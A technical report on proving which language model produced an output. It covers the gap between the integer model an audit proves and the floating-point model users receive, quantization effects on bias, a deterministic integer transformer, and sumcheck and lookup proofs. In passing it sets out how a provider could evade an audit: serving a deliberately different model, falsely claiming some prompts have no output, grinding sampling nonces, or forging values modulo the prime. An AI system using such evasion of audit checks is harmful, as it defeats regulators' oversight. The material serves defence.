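# Closing the gap between the AI model an audit proves and the model that is served

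## The model an audit proves and the model users receive

A proof of inference is data that lets the operator of an AI model convince an outsider that a particular model produced a particular output, without revealing the model's contents. This is useful to auditors because companies that offer language models over the internet rarely let anyone see the models. A regulator who wants to know how often a model gives dangerous instructions can only send it questions and trust that the company is using the right model to answer them. A proof removes most of the need for that trust.

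In most of these systems, the proof covers a version of the model that computes in whole numbers, while the public gets its answers from a version that computes in floating point, the rounded arithmetic of graphics chips. In this report, the original model is the floating-point model as its developer trained and released it. The proven model is the exact function that a proof is about. The served model is whatever produces users' answers: the weights, the arithmetic, the rule for picking words and the settings. The fidelity gap is any difference in behaviour between the proven model and the served model.

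### What a language model computes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Its weights are the numbers set by training. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 32 billion of them. Solberg (2026) used it in *Sable* as the main test case for a proof system. To continue a text, this model turns each token into a row of 5,120 numbers and passes the rows through 64 layers. Each layer multiplies the rows by tables of weights, adds up the products and applies a few non-linear functions, such as the exponential. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The last layer produces one score for each of the 152,064 tokens in the vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the greedy token, and its lead over the runner-up is the margin. A provider can take the greedy token every time,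 or draw a token at random with odds that follow the scores. Either way, the model adds the new token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

Chips usually store these numbers in floating point, as a sign, a few significant binary digits, and an exponent that sets the position of the binary point. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps eight significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. FP8 takes half the space and keeps three or four significant binary digits. Nearly every operation rounds its result.

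Quantization means storing or computing a model's numbers in fewer bits, often as small integers with a shared scale. With a scale of 0.01, the weights 0.312, −1.268 and 0.054 become 31, −127 and 5, and a chip can multiply and add those integers exactly before applying the scale once. Providers do this to save memory and money, whether or not anyone plans to prove anything. An integer model goes further, with every step defined on integers alone, including rounding and the choice of the next token.

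### Commitments, proofs and prime numbers

A commitment is a short public value that fixes a set of weights without revealing them. It has to be binding, so that the provider cannot later produce other weights that match it, and hiding, so that nobody can work out the weights from it. *Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) points out that a proof about a hidden model is of little use without a commitment, because the auditor would learn only that some model gave the answer, not which one.

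The proof involves two parties, a prover (here the provider) and a verifier (the auditor, or anyone else). *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) writes the basic statement as f(x) − y = 0. The input x and the output y are public, and the weights inside f belong to the witness, the part that the prover knows and keeps secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that such a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Soundness means that a verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability.

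The proof's soundness rests on algebra, which is why it uses whole numbers. The prover writes the computation as a very large set of polynomial equations among committed values. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if the verifier picks a random point from an enormous set (about 2^124 possibilities in Solberg's system) and the two sides match there, they almost certainly match everywhere. Even one wrong step among billions will almost certainly cause a mismatch. This argument needs arithmetic without rounding, in which every number except zero has an exact inverse. Integers modulo a prime p meet both requirements. They run from 0 to p − 1, and every result wraps around like the hours on a clock.

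Clock arithmetic has no rounding, and it has no "greater than" either, so designers have to build both. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, prove that b is the rounded value of a/c by showing a remainder r such that

2a + c = 2c·b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c.

For 7/2 this gives 14 + 2 = 4·4 + 0, so b = 4, which is 3.5 rounded up. The prover uses a lookup to show that r is in range, meaning that it occurs in a published table of allowed values. Tables also replace non-linear functions, with one row for each input and its output.

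Because numbers wrap around in modular arithmetic, a false equation can pass the check. Modulo 7, for example, 12 equals 5, so a prover could claim that 3 × 4 = 5. Solberg works modulo a prime of about 2.13 billion, and a single sum of products in Qwen2.5-32B can reach about 537 million, so the proof includes bounds that keep both sides of each equation below the prime.

Floating-point arithmetic can still be proved. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and some digits, all of which are integers, and a prover can write out the rounding rule for every operation. This takes more computation, and for a long time few people tried it on a model of useful size.

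### One audit, from commitment to finding

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran such audits on image classifiers and recommender systems. The provider commits to the training data and the final weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. A user then sends an audit function, such as a program that checks whether a recommender suppresses certain posts. The provider runs it on the hidden data and weights and publishes the result with a proof. Inside the proof, the provider also recomputes the hash of the weights, so it cannot substitute different ones. Checking a proof takes about ten milliseconds. The provider trains in fixed-point numbers (integers with a scale) from the start, so the trained model and the proven model are the same.

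Developers of large language models train in floating point and convert to integers afterwards, if at all. Suppose a provider commits to an integer version of its chatbot. The auditor sends 10,000 prompts that ask for dangerous help, along with a rule for scoring the replies. The provider runs the integer version, counts three harmful replies, and proves the count. The auditor checks the proof and knows, with cryptographic certainty, that the committed integer function gives harmful replies to three of these 10,000 prompts. The provider then goes back to serving customers from its usual floating-point system, which can differ from the integer version at several points.

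The plainest difference between the two models is the rounding of weights and activations. Provers have a reason to round coarsely, because more precise computations take longer to prove. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues raised the precision of their numbers from 12 to 15 binary digits after the point, the time to prove one training step on one image rose from 47.5 to 328 seconds, nearly doubling with each added digit.

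The replaced functions also introduce errors. In the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by dividing each score's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials, a few integer steps can go badly wrong. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give an example where the correct probabilities are one third and two thirds, with all numbers scaled by 1,000. The exponentials become 500 and 1,000 and their sum 1,500, so plain rounded division gives 0 and 1. Scaling the sum back down first rounds it from 1.5 to 2 and gives 0.25 and 0.5, both 25% too low. Multiplying the exponentials by 1,000 again before dividing gives 333 and 667, which is correct to three decimal places once scaled back. A careful designer will find the third version, but even then the proven softmax only approximates the one in production.

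The served model may not be a single function. Its floating-point results for the same input can change with the chip, the number of requests it handles together, and the reduction order (the order in which the chip adds the terms of a long sum). No single integer function can match all of those results.

The audited and served models can also differ in how the next token is chosen. In Solberg's integer model, a token whose probability is below about 1/8,192 of the leading token's can never appear. A floating-point sampler without such a cut-off will occasionally produce one, which adds up to a meaningful number of replies over millions of conversations. An audit that uses only greedy tokens doesn't cover these replies.

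Finally, two systems with identical weights can have different settings. Most providers put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's text. Solberg treats this prompt as part of the statement being proved, so a verifier must receive the whole token sequence. A proof over a sequence with a hidden opening would prove a different statement. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, counts much more as part of the served configuration, including number formats, templates, the sampling rule and its secret key, and the stopping rules.

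A provider could also make the two versions differ on purpose, so an auditor cannot treat the gap as harmless noise.

Whether the gap becomes visible depends on what the provider proves. Peng and colleagues distinguish verifiable testing, which proves a score on a test set, from verifiable inference, which proves one answer to one input. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) covers verifiable inference, in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Song notes that the two versions drift apart on long texts and near ties, so if the response really came from a floating-point system, the mismatch soon comes to light and an honest provider has no valid proof to offer. In verifiable testing, the proof of the three harmful replies stays valid however the served model behaves, so no failed proof reveals the mismatch.

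### Why a high average agreement is not enough

Developers usually cite an agreement rate to show that the integer version is a close copy. This rate is the share of text positions at which two versions have the same greedy token. Solberg gives rates of about 82% to 93% for recent integer models, but even a rate of 99% would leave a safety finding mostly unsupported.

This is partly because replies are long and each token depends on all the earlier ones. If the two versions disagreed independently at 1% of positions, they would produce the same 200-token reply about 13% of the time (0.99 to the power 200). This estimate is rough because real disagreements cluster at uncertain positions. Many changed replies are also harmless because they only word the same answer differently. But one token can change a reply's opening from "Sure" to "Sorry", and the rest of the reply depends on that token.

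The other part is arithmetic. Suppose the agreement held for whole replies, so that the two versions earned the same verdict on 99% of the auditor's prompts. Their rates of harmful replies could still differ by as much as one percentage point. That hardly matters for a property found in about half of replies, but if the audited model gave three harmful replies in 10,000, the served model could give anywhere from 0 to 103. Audits for dangerous behaviour nearly always concern rates about this small, well below the amount of disagreement that an average agreement figure allows.

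Solberg also measured this average agreement on WikiText-2, a collection of English Wikipedia articles. This is common for such comparisons, but an auditor sends unusual prompts, often in several languages. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) found that, averaged over five quantization methods, answers to harmful instructions changed more in other languages than in English. A copy that closely matches the original on English Wikipedia articles may therefore match it less well on an auditor's prompts.

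### Compression and a property that audits test

There is direct evidence from ordinary quantization, which providers have applied to served models for years. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, an opinion article for Tech Policy Press, Ferrara (2026) told policymakers that "an evaluation is only valid for the artifact it was run on". Ferrara argues that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly rely on evaluations, and that a certificate that omits the tested model's precision may describe a model that no user receives.

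The experiments behind the article are in Ferrara's *QuantiBias* (2026), and their results are less clear than its headline. Ferrara ran the usual release tests on several builds of Qwen3.6-27B, from 16 bits per weight down to about one. On every compressed build, the refusal rate for openly harmful requests stayed at 98%, and the rate of unbiased answers to multiple-choice questions stayed near 97%. On open-ended requests in eight languages, though, an independent judge (another company's language model) flagged stereotypes in 23.8%, 26.7% and 26.6% of the answers from three builds, running from 4-bit to 1-bit. The standard tests miss this high rate of stereotyping, but the rate is roughly flat across the three builds. It rose steadily, from 4.2% to 7.8%, only when the judge came from the tested model's own family, and Ferrara treats the effect of compression on this probe as provisional.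 A second benchmark, of about 960 text continuations per build, gives better evidence that compression increases bias, with the independent judge flagging 13.5% of them at 4 bits and 23.0% at 2 bits. Letting the model reason before it answered roughly halved the stereotype rate on Qwen, by the in-family judge's count, but had almost no effect on Gemma, a model from Google.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) have the stronger design in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. They quantized ten models with between 0.5 and 14 billion weights in five ways each, then put the same questions from 13 bias datasets to the originals and every quantized version, collecting 5.1 million responses. This let them see changes in individual answers as well as in totals. Switches in opposite directions cancelled out, so the overall bias score showed no statistically significant change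 on datasets where up to 21% of responses had switched between biased and unbiased.

The changes did not cancel out for every group. In one 4-bit version of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased responses about short people fell by 14.1%, while in a 4-bit version of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, biased responses about men rose by 18.6%. If an auditor had certified either original model for its treatment of the affected group, that certification would have been wrong for the compressed copy, and the overall score would not have shown the change.

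The study was limited to questions in English. For open-ended answers, the researchers used an automatic classifier that, on some datasets, was wrong about half the time or more when it flagged a change, so they call those switching rates upper bounds. The most important result for proofs is that rounding the weights to 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the overall bias measures, compared with 9 to 13% for the 4-bit methods. This result may not hold for proven 8-bit integer models, because the versions tested kept their activations in 16 bits and their non-linear functions in floating point, and a proven integer model changes those too. Solberg's proven integer model agrees with its original less often than conventional 8-bit versions of the same model do.

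A plausible explanation for why some properties survive quantization and others shift is the margin, the score difference between a good continuation and a bad one. Ferrara treats quantization as a random push on this margin. If m is the margin for a given prompt and σ is the typical size of the push, the chance that the bad continuation wins is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each bit removed from the weights doubles σ. At m = 4σ the chance is about 1 in 30,000, and removing one bit raises it to about 1 in 44. At m = σ/2 the chance is already 31% before that bit is removed. Developers train directly for refusing openly harmful requests, so the margins there tend to be wide. They train less hard against an unprompted stereotype in the fourth paragraph of an answer, so the margins there tend to be narrower. The formula is a simplification, which Ferrara offers as an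 account of the mechanism and not as a proof, but Hua and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. Answers the original model was uncertain about switched 10 to 20% of the time on most datasets, while confident answers mostly switched less than 2% of the time. An audit that probes for weak spots is largely looking for answers with narrow margins, which quantization is more likely to change.

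### Ways to remove the gap

Measuring the gap more carefully has limited value, since the measurement would have to cover every prompt that matters. Developers of proof systems have instead taken several approaches to removing it. The most direct is to serve the integer model, so that users receive exactly the function that the proof covers. Solberg argues for this approach, whose drawback is any quality the integer version loses.

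A provider that wants to keep its floating-point system can instead prove the production arithmetic. It can prove the arithmetic bit for bit, including every rounding. Or it can publish a rounding contract, which limits how far each operation's computed result may lie from its exact value, and prove that the operations stayed within those limits. Song takes the second approach.

Another option is to leave both models as they are and prove that no score differs between them by more than some amount ε. The two versions must then choose the same greedy token wherever the margin exceeds 2ε.

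## Defining a transformer in integers only

Serving the proven model closes the fidelity gap only if that model has one possible output for each input. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services and open-source engines can return different text for the same prompt, even when the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Solberg therefore rebuilds Qwen2.5-32B as an integer function, with a written rule for every rounding, table and tie.

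### Why integers give the same result on every machine

Floating-point sums depend on the order of addition because the chip rounds each partial sum. BF16 has eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258. Integer sums need no rounding, so the total is the same however many threads the chip divides the work among.

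Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, tested whether tritify, an integer-only program for running models, produces the same output on different hardware. An Apple processor and an AMD server processor, which have different instruction sets, ran a small Qwen model on the same 512 tokens. Their output scores had the same SHA-256 hash, so every bit matched. The hash was also the same with one thread as with sixteen, and three networked machines that shared a 106-billion-parameter model produced the same bits as a single machine. The evidence for GPUs is more limited, because Karim has compared a GPU with a CPU on one matrix product but not yet on a whole model.

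Even with integers, the order of operations matters again as soon as a step rounds. If halves round up, halving 3 and 5 separately gives 2 + 3 = 5, while halving their sum gives 4. As Karim notes, a definition also has to fix the integer width, the overflow behavior, the rounding rule, the order of shifts and sums, and the schedule. Ordinary quantized models can leave some of these choices unspecified. In tests of standard engines on Nvidia GPUs, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found genuine non-determinism in some but not all models with integer quantization.

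Floating-point hardware can compute an integer function exactly. Solberg's serving engine computes its attention products on a GPU's 16-bit floating-point units and adds them up in 32-bit floating point. The 32-bit format represents every integer below 2^24 exactly, and the function keeps each partial sum under that limit, so nothing is rounded.

### Integer-only networks before proofs

Integer-only inference started as a way to run networks on phones. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues at Google designed it for image models in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017), along with a training procedure that preserved accuracy after quantization. They wanted fast inference on the device, and integer hardware was common and efficient.

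Transformers, the architecture behind language models, were harder to convert because every layer uses exponentials, divisions and square roots. *Towards Fully 8-bit Integer Inference for the Transformer Model* (2020) was an early attempt. *I-BERT* (2021) gave integer-only versions of the exponential, the softmax and the normalization for BERT, a language model mostly used to classify text. Its exponential works for negative inputs, which is enough for a softmax once the largest score has been subtracted from the others. The method removes as many whole multiples of ln 2 (about 0.693) from the input as it can and approximates e^p for the remainder p as 0.3585(p + 1.353)² + 0.344. It then halves the result once for each multiple removed, which a chip does by shifting the binary digits one place. For e^−2, it removes two multiples, which leaves p = −0.614. The formula gives 0.540, and two halvings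 give 0.1350. The true value is 0.1353.

*I-LLM* (2024) extended integer-only inference to large language models such as LLaMA, with scales recomputed for each input. For a proof, each intermediate value must also stay small enough that the equations don't wrap around modulo the prime, and no step may leave the prover a choice. Solberg also uses tables where I-BERT uses a polynomial.

### Rounding a row to eight bits

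Between layers, Solberg's function stores each activation as a 24-bit integer with ten bits after the binary point, which allows values from −8,192 to just under 8,192 in steps of 1/1,024. These integers hold the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its results. Matrix products only take integers from −127 to 127, so the function has to reduce the values in a row to that range before multiplying them.

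The rule picks the smallest exponent e for which every entry a of the row satisfies

−127.5 · 2^e ≤ a < 127.5 · 2^e,

then divides each entry by 2^e and rounds to the nearest integer, with halves going up.

For the row (1000, −300, 52), an exponent of 2 covers values only up to 510, which is too small for 1,000. An exponent of 3 covers values up to 1,020, so the function divides by 8. That gives 125, −37.5 and 6.5, which round to (125, −37, 7). The product with the weights (3, −2, 5) is 375 + 74 + 35 = 484. Multiplying by 8 scales it back to 3,872, while the exact product of the original row is 3,860. Rounding −37.5 up lowers the result by 8 and rounding 6.5 up raises it by 20, for a total error of 12.

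The error affects quality but not the proof, which requires only that 484 be the one possible answer. Each part of the rule helps ensure this. The row would also fit with an exponent of 4, as (63, −19, 3), but 63 would then represent 1,008. Without the word "smallest", a prover could therefore choose between two versions of the same activation. The range includes its lower end and excludes its upper end because −127.5 rounds up to −127, which fits, while 127.5 rounds up to 128, which doesn't.

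The scales also can't vary along the axis that the chip sums over. In the example, the whole row shares the exponent 3. Each column of a weight matrix also has a single exponent, so one shift after the sum applies the combined scale. If the scale changed from entry to entry, the chip would have to align the products before adding them, which would require either rounding every term or using much larger numbers. With shared scales, a sum has at most 32,768 products of at most 16,129 each, so a 32-bit total can't overflow.

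Giving each row its own exponent also makes the result independent of the batch. Each row belongs to one token of one request, so other requests cannot affect how it is rounded. Karim's program instead uses one scale for a whole table of activations, set by the largest value in it, so a large activation in one row changes the rounding of all the others. This is harmless when the same table is run again, but it would make answers depend on which requests a server grouped together. Solberg's engine serves many requests at once and computes each of them exactly as it would alone.

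The eight-bit limit comes from the proof and the hardware, and integer arithmetic itself can be much more precise. Karim's weights have about 19 bits, and in a synthetic 512-token test of the small Qwen model, the integer version matched the floating-point version's greedy token at 509 positions. Sums of products that wide would far exceed the prime in Solberg's proof.

### One layer

A layer of Solberg's function begins by rounding its row to eight bits and normalizing it. Qwen's normalization divides a row by the square root of its mean square, so that rows of very different sizes are similar in size when they enter the next product. The integer version first adds up the squares, plus one so that the sum is never zero. For the row (125, −37, 7) this gives 17,044. It then writes the sum as 2^(2E) · δ, dropping any remainder, where δ lies between 16,384 and 65,535. Here E is 0 and δ is 17,044.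 Because the exponent 2E is even, the square root of 2^(2E) is exactly 2^E.

A table with one entry for each δ gives 127 · 2^15/√δ as an integer, here 31,876. The function multiplies each entry of the row by that number, divides by 2^15 and rounds, which gives (122, −36, 7). The new row has length about 127. Any other row would also have length about 127 times a power of two, and that power goes into the next shift. The exponent 3 from the earlier rounding drops out, because normalization cancels any factor shared by the whole row.

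Next, the layer multiplies the normalized row by three weight matrices to get queries, keys and values. In each of 40 parallel heads, attention compares a token's query with its own key and those of all earlier tokens, then uses the scores to take a weighted average of their values. The function rounds queries, keys and values to eight bits with fixed exponents for each head, and clips anything beyond ±127. It also rotates pairs of entries in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, using public tables of sines and cosines stored as 16-bit integers.

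Each attention score is an exact sum of 128 products. The function finds the largest score M in the row and looks up every other score s in an exponential table, which holds

P = 1,024 · exp(−c(M − s)), rounded to an integer,

where the constant c converts integer scores to the model's own units. The exponents of the queries and keys always add up to the same constant, so one table serves every head in every layer. If three scores lie 0, 1 and 3 units below the maximum, the table gives 1,024, 377 and 51. Their sum is 1,452, so the weights are 0.7052, 0.2596 and 0.0351. The exact softmax gives 0.7054, 0.2595 and 0.0351. A token whose score lies more than about 7.6 units below the maximum gets a weight of exactly zero.

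To compute the weighted average, the function multiplies each P by the matching value and adds the products in blocks of 4,096 positions. It rounds the total of each block, adds the rounded totals and multiplies by a reciprocal from another table. Without the blocks, the sums for a long text would exceed the prime. Because of the rounding, moving a block boundary could change the answer, so the definition fixes the boundaries. An engine can divide the work inside a block in any way, since those sums are exact.

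The tables are usually filled by calling a floating-point exponential, which different platforms' libraries can round differently. Solberg requires each entry of the exponential table to be the integer nearest to the exact real value. The program that fills the table computes in double precision and repeats the calculation with 60 digits for any entry within 0.0001 of a rounding boundary. A published hash fixes the tables and all the other constants outside the weights.

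The function rounds the attention result to eight bits again, multiplies it by another weight matrix and adds it to the residual stream. The second half of the layer, a feed-forward network, normalizes the row again and multiplies it by each of two matrices. It applies SiLU, a smooth non-linear function, to one of the results, again using a table. The function then multiplies the two results entry by entry, rounds the row to eight bits, applies a last matrix and adds the product to the residual stream. It clips both sums at the 24-bit limits. The function always performs these additions in the same order because clipping, like rounding, makes the result depend on the order.

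### Choosing the next token

After 64 layers, the function produces one integer score per token, in units of 1/256. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest score or, if two tie, the one with the lower number. Qwen3-30B-A3B, another model that Solberg converts, needs a similar rule inside its layers because each layer picks 8 of 128 small networks for every token. Ties there also go to the network with the lower number.

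Random sampling can still produce a single output if the randomness counts as part of the input. The client sends a nonce, a fresh 256-bit random number. The seed is a hash of the nonce, the commitment to the weights, the prompt and the decoding settings, so the provider can't pick it, and anyone with the statement can recompute it. A second hash, of the seed and the token's position in the reply, gives a number u between 0 and 2^30 − 1.

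The function then turns scores into integer weights with a table like the one for attention, but with 4,096 as the largest value. Suppose the temperature is 1 and only three tokens have nonzero weights, with scores 0, 1 and 3 units below the top score. Their weights are 4,096, 1,507 and 204, which add up to 5,807. The function computes w = u · 5,807/2^30, rounded down, and picks the first token if w is below 4,096, the second if it is from 4,096 to 5,602, and the third otherwise. If u is three quarters of 2^30, w is 4,355 and the function picks the second token. No other token is valid for that prompt and nonce, so a proof can cover the draw as well as the scores.

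### Outliers and the conversion from BF16

A developer still has to turn the BF16 weights into integers that suit this function, and the main obstacle is outliers. A few activation channels in large language models have values far larger than the rest. If the first entry of the example row were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the row would need exponent 10 and would become (98, 0, 0), losing the other two entries.

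One remedy, SmoothQuant, divides each large activation channel by a constant and multiplies the matching weights by the same constant, which leaves the product unchanged. *DFRot* (2024) argues that this only moves the outliers from the activations into the weights, and that when the outliers are very large, no constant works well for both.

More recent methods rotate the row instead. A rotation keeps a row's length but mixes its entries, so (1000, 0, 0, 0) can become (500, 500, 500, 500). Applying the reverse rotation to the weights in advance cancels the effect on the product. *SpinQuant* (2024) found that after a random rotation, every layer had a kurtosis of about 3. Kurtosis is a statistic that grows with the number of extreme values and is about 3 for a normal distribution. SpinQuant improves on random rotations by training them. *ReSpinQuant* (2026) argues that a single rotation for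 the whole model, trained or not, is a compromise because the outliers differ from layer to layer.

Solberg follows QuaRot, an earlier method with a fixed random rotation, and generates the rotation from a public seed. The rotation mixes the channels of the residual stream, and the conversion program builds it into the neighbouring weight matrices before rounding them. The normalization depends only on a row's length, which a rotation preserves, so it works the same way on a rotated row. The rotation therefore adds no step for the provider to run or prove.

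The program then sets the fixed exponents by running 1,024 tokens of English technical text through the model and recording the largest values. The first token of a prompt can attend only to itself, and some tokens in that position produce far larger activations than any from the text. The program therefore also tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token and widens the ranges where necessary.

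Query and key exponents must add up to a constant set by the attention head that needs the widest range, which leaves most other heads with range to spare. When Solberg gave all of this spare range to the keys, most layers of the Qwen3 models used only about two of the keys' eight bits. Dividing it between queries and keys to minimize rounding noise recovered much of the lost precision without changing the proof.

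Converting Qwen2.5-32B takes under four minutes on one GPU. The conversion uses floating point, so repeating it on other hardware could produce a different weight in rare ties. The committed integers would still define the served function, but a single different weight would change the commitment. An auditor who repeats the conversion to check that the integers came from the open BF16 model might therefore see a mismatch even if the provider is honest.

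### Inputs that have no output

Solberg's function has at most one output for each input, and it may have none for some inputs because several steps have a fixed range and no rule for values outside it. For example, the input to the SiLU table must lie between −16,384 and 16,384, and some shifts have a maximum size. A left shift, which makes a number larger, must also produce a result that fits in 24 bits. Ordinary text regularly requires left shifts. In a sample of Wikipedia text, 1.7% of the rows in the steps concerned needed one. When a value leaves its range, an honest prover stops, and the client gets neither an answer nor a proof.

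Solberg could have clipped these values too, as other steps do. One reason not to is probably the extra work of proving, since a clipped output takes three committed values in the proof and an output that is only rounded takes one.

A gap of this kind gives the provider an excuse to refuse. In the earlier example, an integer chatbot gave harmful replies to three of 10,000 prompts. If the provider could falsely claim that those three prompts had no defined output, it would report no harmful replies, and all its proofs would still be valid. With open weights, anyone can run the function to check such a claim. With hidden weights, the auditor can't, so the audit would need either a proof that a value left its range or a rule that counts every refusal against the provider.

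Sampling gives a provider another reason to refuse requests, because the provider could keep refusing until a client's new nonce produces a seed it likes. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals for each prompt, or send a nonce only after the provider has committed to answering.

To see how often the function is undefined, Solberg ran it with the range checks recorded instead of enforced. The real text was 3.45 million tokens from a test set of Wikipedia articles, 1,319 school mathematics prompts and 2,000 prompts from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Another 160 sequences of 4,096 tokens each were meant to strain the model. Each consisted of a single repeated token, random tokens, random digits, random bytes, or repeated phrases like those used to hijack a chatbot's instructions. No sequence left the allowed ranges on Qwen2.5-32B or either Qwen3 model.

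Much of the text in the 3.45 million tokens is repeated. Every mathematics prompt opens with the same eight worked examples, and many exam prompts also share their opening examples. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so a repeated opening produces the same values every time and tests nothing new. The scan also covered only prompts, not the tokens the model would generate in response.

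A test on ordinary text can miss such inputs. In an earlier version of the function, seven tokens of Qwen3-32B and two of Qwen3-30B-A3B had no output when they came first in a prompt. All nine were rare tokens whose first row of activations was unusually small. Solberg added limits on the shifts to cover them, and the models' predictions on the Wikipedia text and answers to the mathematics problems did not change. With these limits, every token in the Qwen3 vocabulary has an output when it comes first. There are far too many longer prompts to test one by one. A provider could use its model's weights to search for prompts that have no output, but none of the 160 difficult sequences came from a search that used the weights.

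## Proving the integer model's answers

A provider that serves Solberg's integer function claims that the committed weights turn each prompt into exactly the tokens in the reply. An auditor who had the weights could check this by running the function again. The provider has to prove it to anyone else.

The provider generates the reply first and proves it afterwards. Generating 200 tokens takes 200 runs through the model, but once the reply exists, the prover can pass the prompt and reply through the model together in one run and show that, at each position of the reply, the function picks the token that comes next. Solberg proves replies this way. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) also certify the finished text in *DeepProve*. They point out that proving the generation would need either a set of equations that grows with the square of the text's length or a computationally heavy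 model of the computer's memory.

For a 4,096-token text, Solberg's prover commits to the weights of Qwen2.5-32B and about 83 billion intermediate values from the single pass through the model. The verifier never sees most of these intermediate values.

### Checking a matrix product

Most of the computation in a transformer is matrix multiplication. The sumcheck protocol, published in 1992, lets a verifier check a product without computing it. If matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

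The protocol first shrinks each matrix with random numbers. Suppose the verifier draws 3 for the rows and 2 for the columns. The two factors always add up to 1, so the protocol takes −2 times the first row plus 3 times the second. This shrinks A to (7, 8) and C to (91, 106). The column factors are −1 and 2, which shrink B to (7, 9) and the remaining row of C to 121. If C is correct, 7 · 7 + 8 · 9 must equal 121, and it does. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50 in C, C would have shrunk to 127 and the check would have failed.

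The verifier can't do this shrinking itself, because it has neither the weights in B nor the activations in A. So the prover writes the two products, 49 and 72, as values of one polynomial. The expression 7 + k equals 7 at k = 0 and 8 at k = 1, and 7 + 2k equals 7 and 9. Multiplying them gives

g(k) = (7 + k)(7 + 2k) = 49 + 21k + 2k².

The prover sends the three coefficients. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 121, draws another random number, say 5, and computes g(5) = 204. The claim about the whole matrix product now depends on two numbers. A, shrunk with 3 for its rows and 5 for its columns, should give 12, and B, shrunk with 5 for its rows and 2 for its columns, should give 17. Their product, 12 · 17 = 204, matches g(5). The commitment lets the prover show that the two numbers are correct without sending the matrices.

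To defend 127, a prover would have to send a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 127. For example, 52 + 21k + 2k² meets that condition, but its value at 5 is 207, while 12 · 17 is 204. Any such replacement agrees with the right polynomial at no more than two points, so a check at a randomly drawn point will almost certainly expose it.

Longer sums need one round for each binary digit of the index, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes twelve rounds. In each round the prover sends only a few numbers. In a transformer, the claim about C comes from whatever step uses C next, so the prover starts at the chosen tokens and works backwards through the layers. Each sumcheck turns a claim about a step's output into claims about its input and its weights. The prover doesn't need to commit separately to the sums inside the matrix products, because the sumcheck links them to the values before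 and after them.

The prover computes each random number as a hash of everything it has sent so far, so an auditor doesn't have to be online to supply them. This standard method is called the Fiat–Shamir transform. Changing an earlier message changes all the later random numbers, so the prover can fit its messages to them only by trying again and again. A proof for 4,096 tokens uses about 506,000 of these numbers.

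### Lookups for the steps that are not products

Sumcheck works for sums and products, but the exponential in the softmax is neither, so the prover looks it up in a table. Solberg combines all the fixed tables, including the ranges that bound remainders, into one with about 67 million rows. A tag on each row identifies its original table.

Solberg uses a method called LogUp to check the lookups. Suppose that a table holds the numbers 1 to 4 and that a prover has looked up 2, 4 and 2. The verifier draws a random Z and checks that

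1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 2) = 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 4).

The left side has one fraction per lookup, and the right side has one per table row, multiplied by the number of times the prover says it used that row. A value missing from the table, such as 7, would add 1/(Z − 7) to the left side only, so the two sides would be equal at no more than a few values of Z. For a function, the verifier first combines input x and output y into one number, x + βy, with a random β. In the previous section's softmax example, the table entry for a score one unit below the maximum was 377, so a prover that used 378 would be looking up a row that doesn't exist.

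Range lookups also prove comparisons. To show that a token has the highest score, the prover subtracts every other token's score from it and looks up each difference in the range from 0 to 2^24 − 1. If another token had a higher score, the difference would be negative, which modulo the prime is a huge number outside the range. Ties go to the token with the lower number, so for tokens numbered lower than the chosen one, the prover subtracts 1 from the difference before looking it up. In Qwen2.5-32B this takes 152,064 lookups for each generated token.

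LogUp has a weakness in modular arithmetic. If a prover uses the same false value, say 7, p times, where p is the prime, the fractions add up to p/(Z − 7). This is zero modulo p, so the false value disappears from the sum. It takes about 2.13 billion copies, more than a small proof's total number of lookups, but a proof for 4,096 tokens makes 108 billion. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into chunks of at most 2^30, about half the prime, and each chunk has its own count of how often the prover used each row.

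### Keeping every value below the prime

If even one bound is missing, a false equation can pass modulo the prime. The normalization step is an example. It writes a row's sum of squares as a power of four times a number between 16,384 and 65,535, plus any remainder. For a sum of 130,050, the correct result is 4 · 32,512 with a remainder of 2. If the sum is below 16,384, the function multiplies it by a power of four to bring it into that range.

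Without a further check, a dishonest prover could treat 130,050 as one of the small sums and multiply it by 2^14. The result is 2,130,739,200, which leaves 32,767 modulo the prime 2,130,706,433. That remainder lies in the permitted range, so the equation holds, but the next matrix product would use a scale that is wrong by a factor of 256. Solberg prevents this with one more lookup, which shows that any sum the function multiplies up was below 65,536 beforehand. After multiplication by 2^14, such a sum is still below 2^30, and therefore below the prime.

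These gaps are easy to leave open. During development, a random search found inputs for which a false result from another step, a left shift after a matrix product, would have passed the checks. Solberg added a bound there too, and a test to confirm that the verifier rejects the forged rows.

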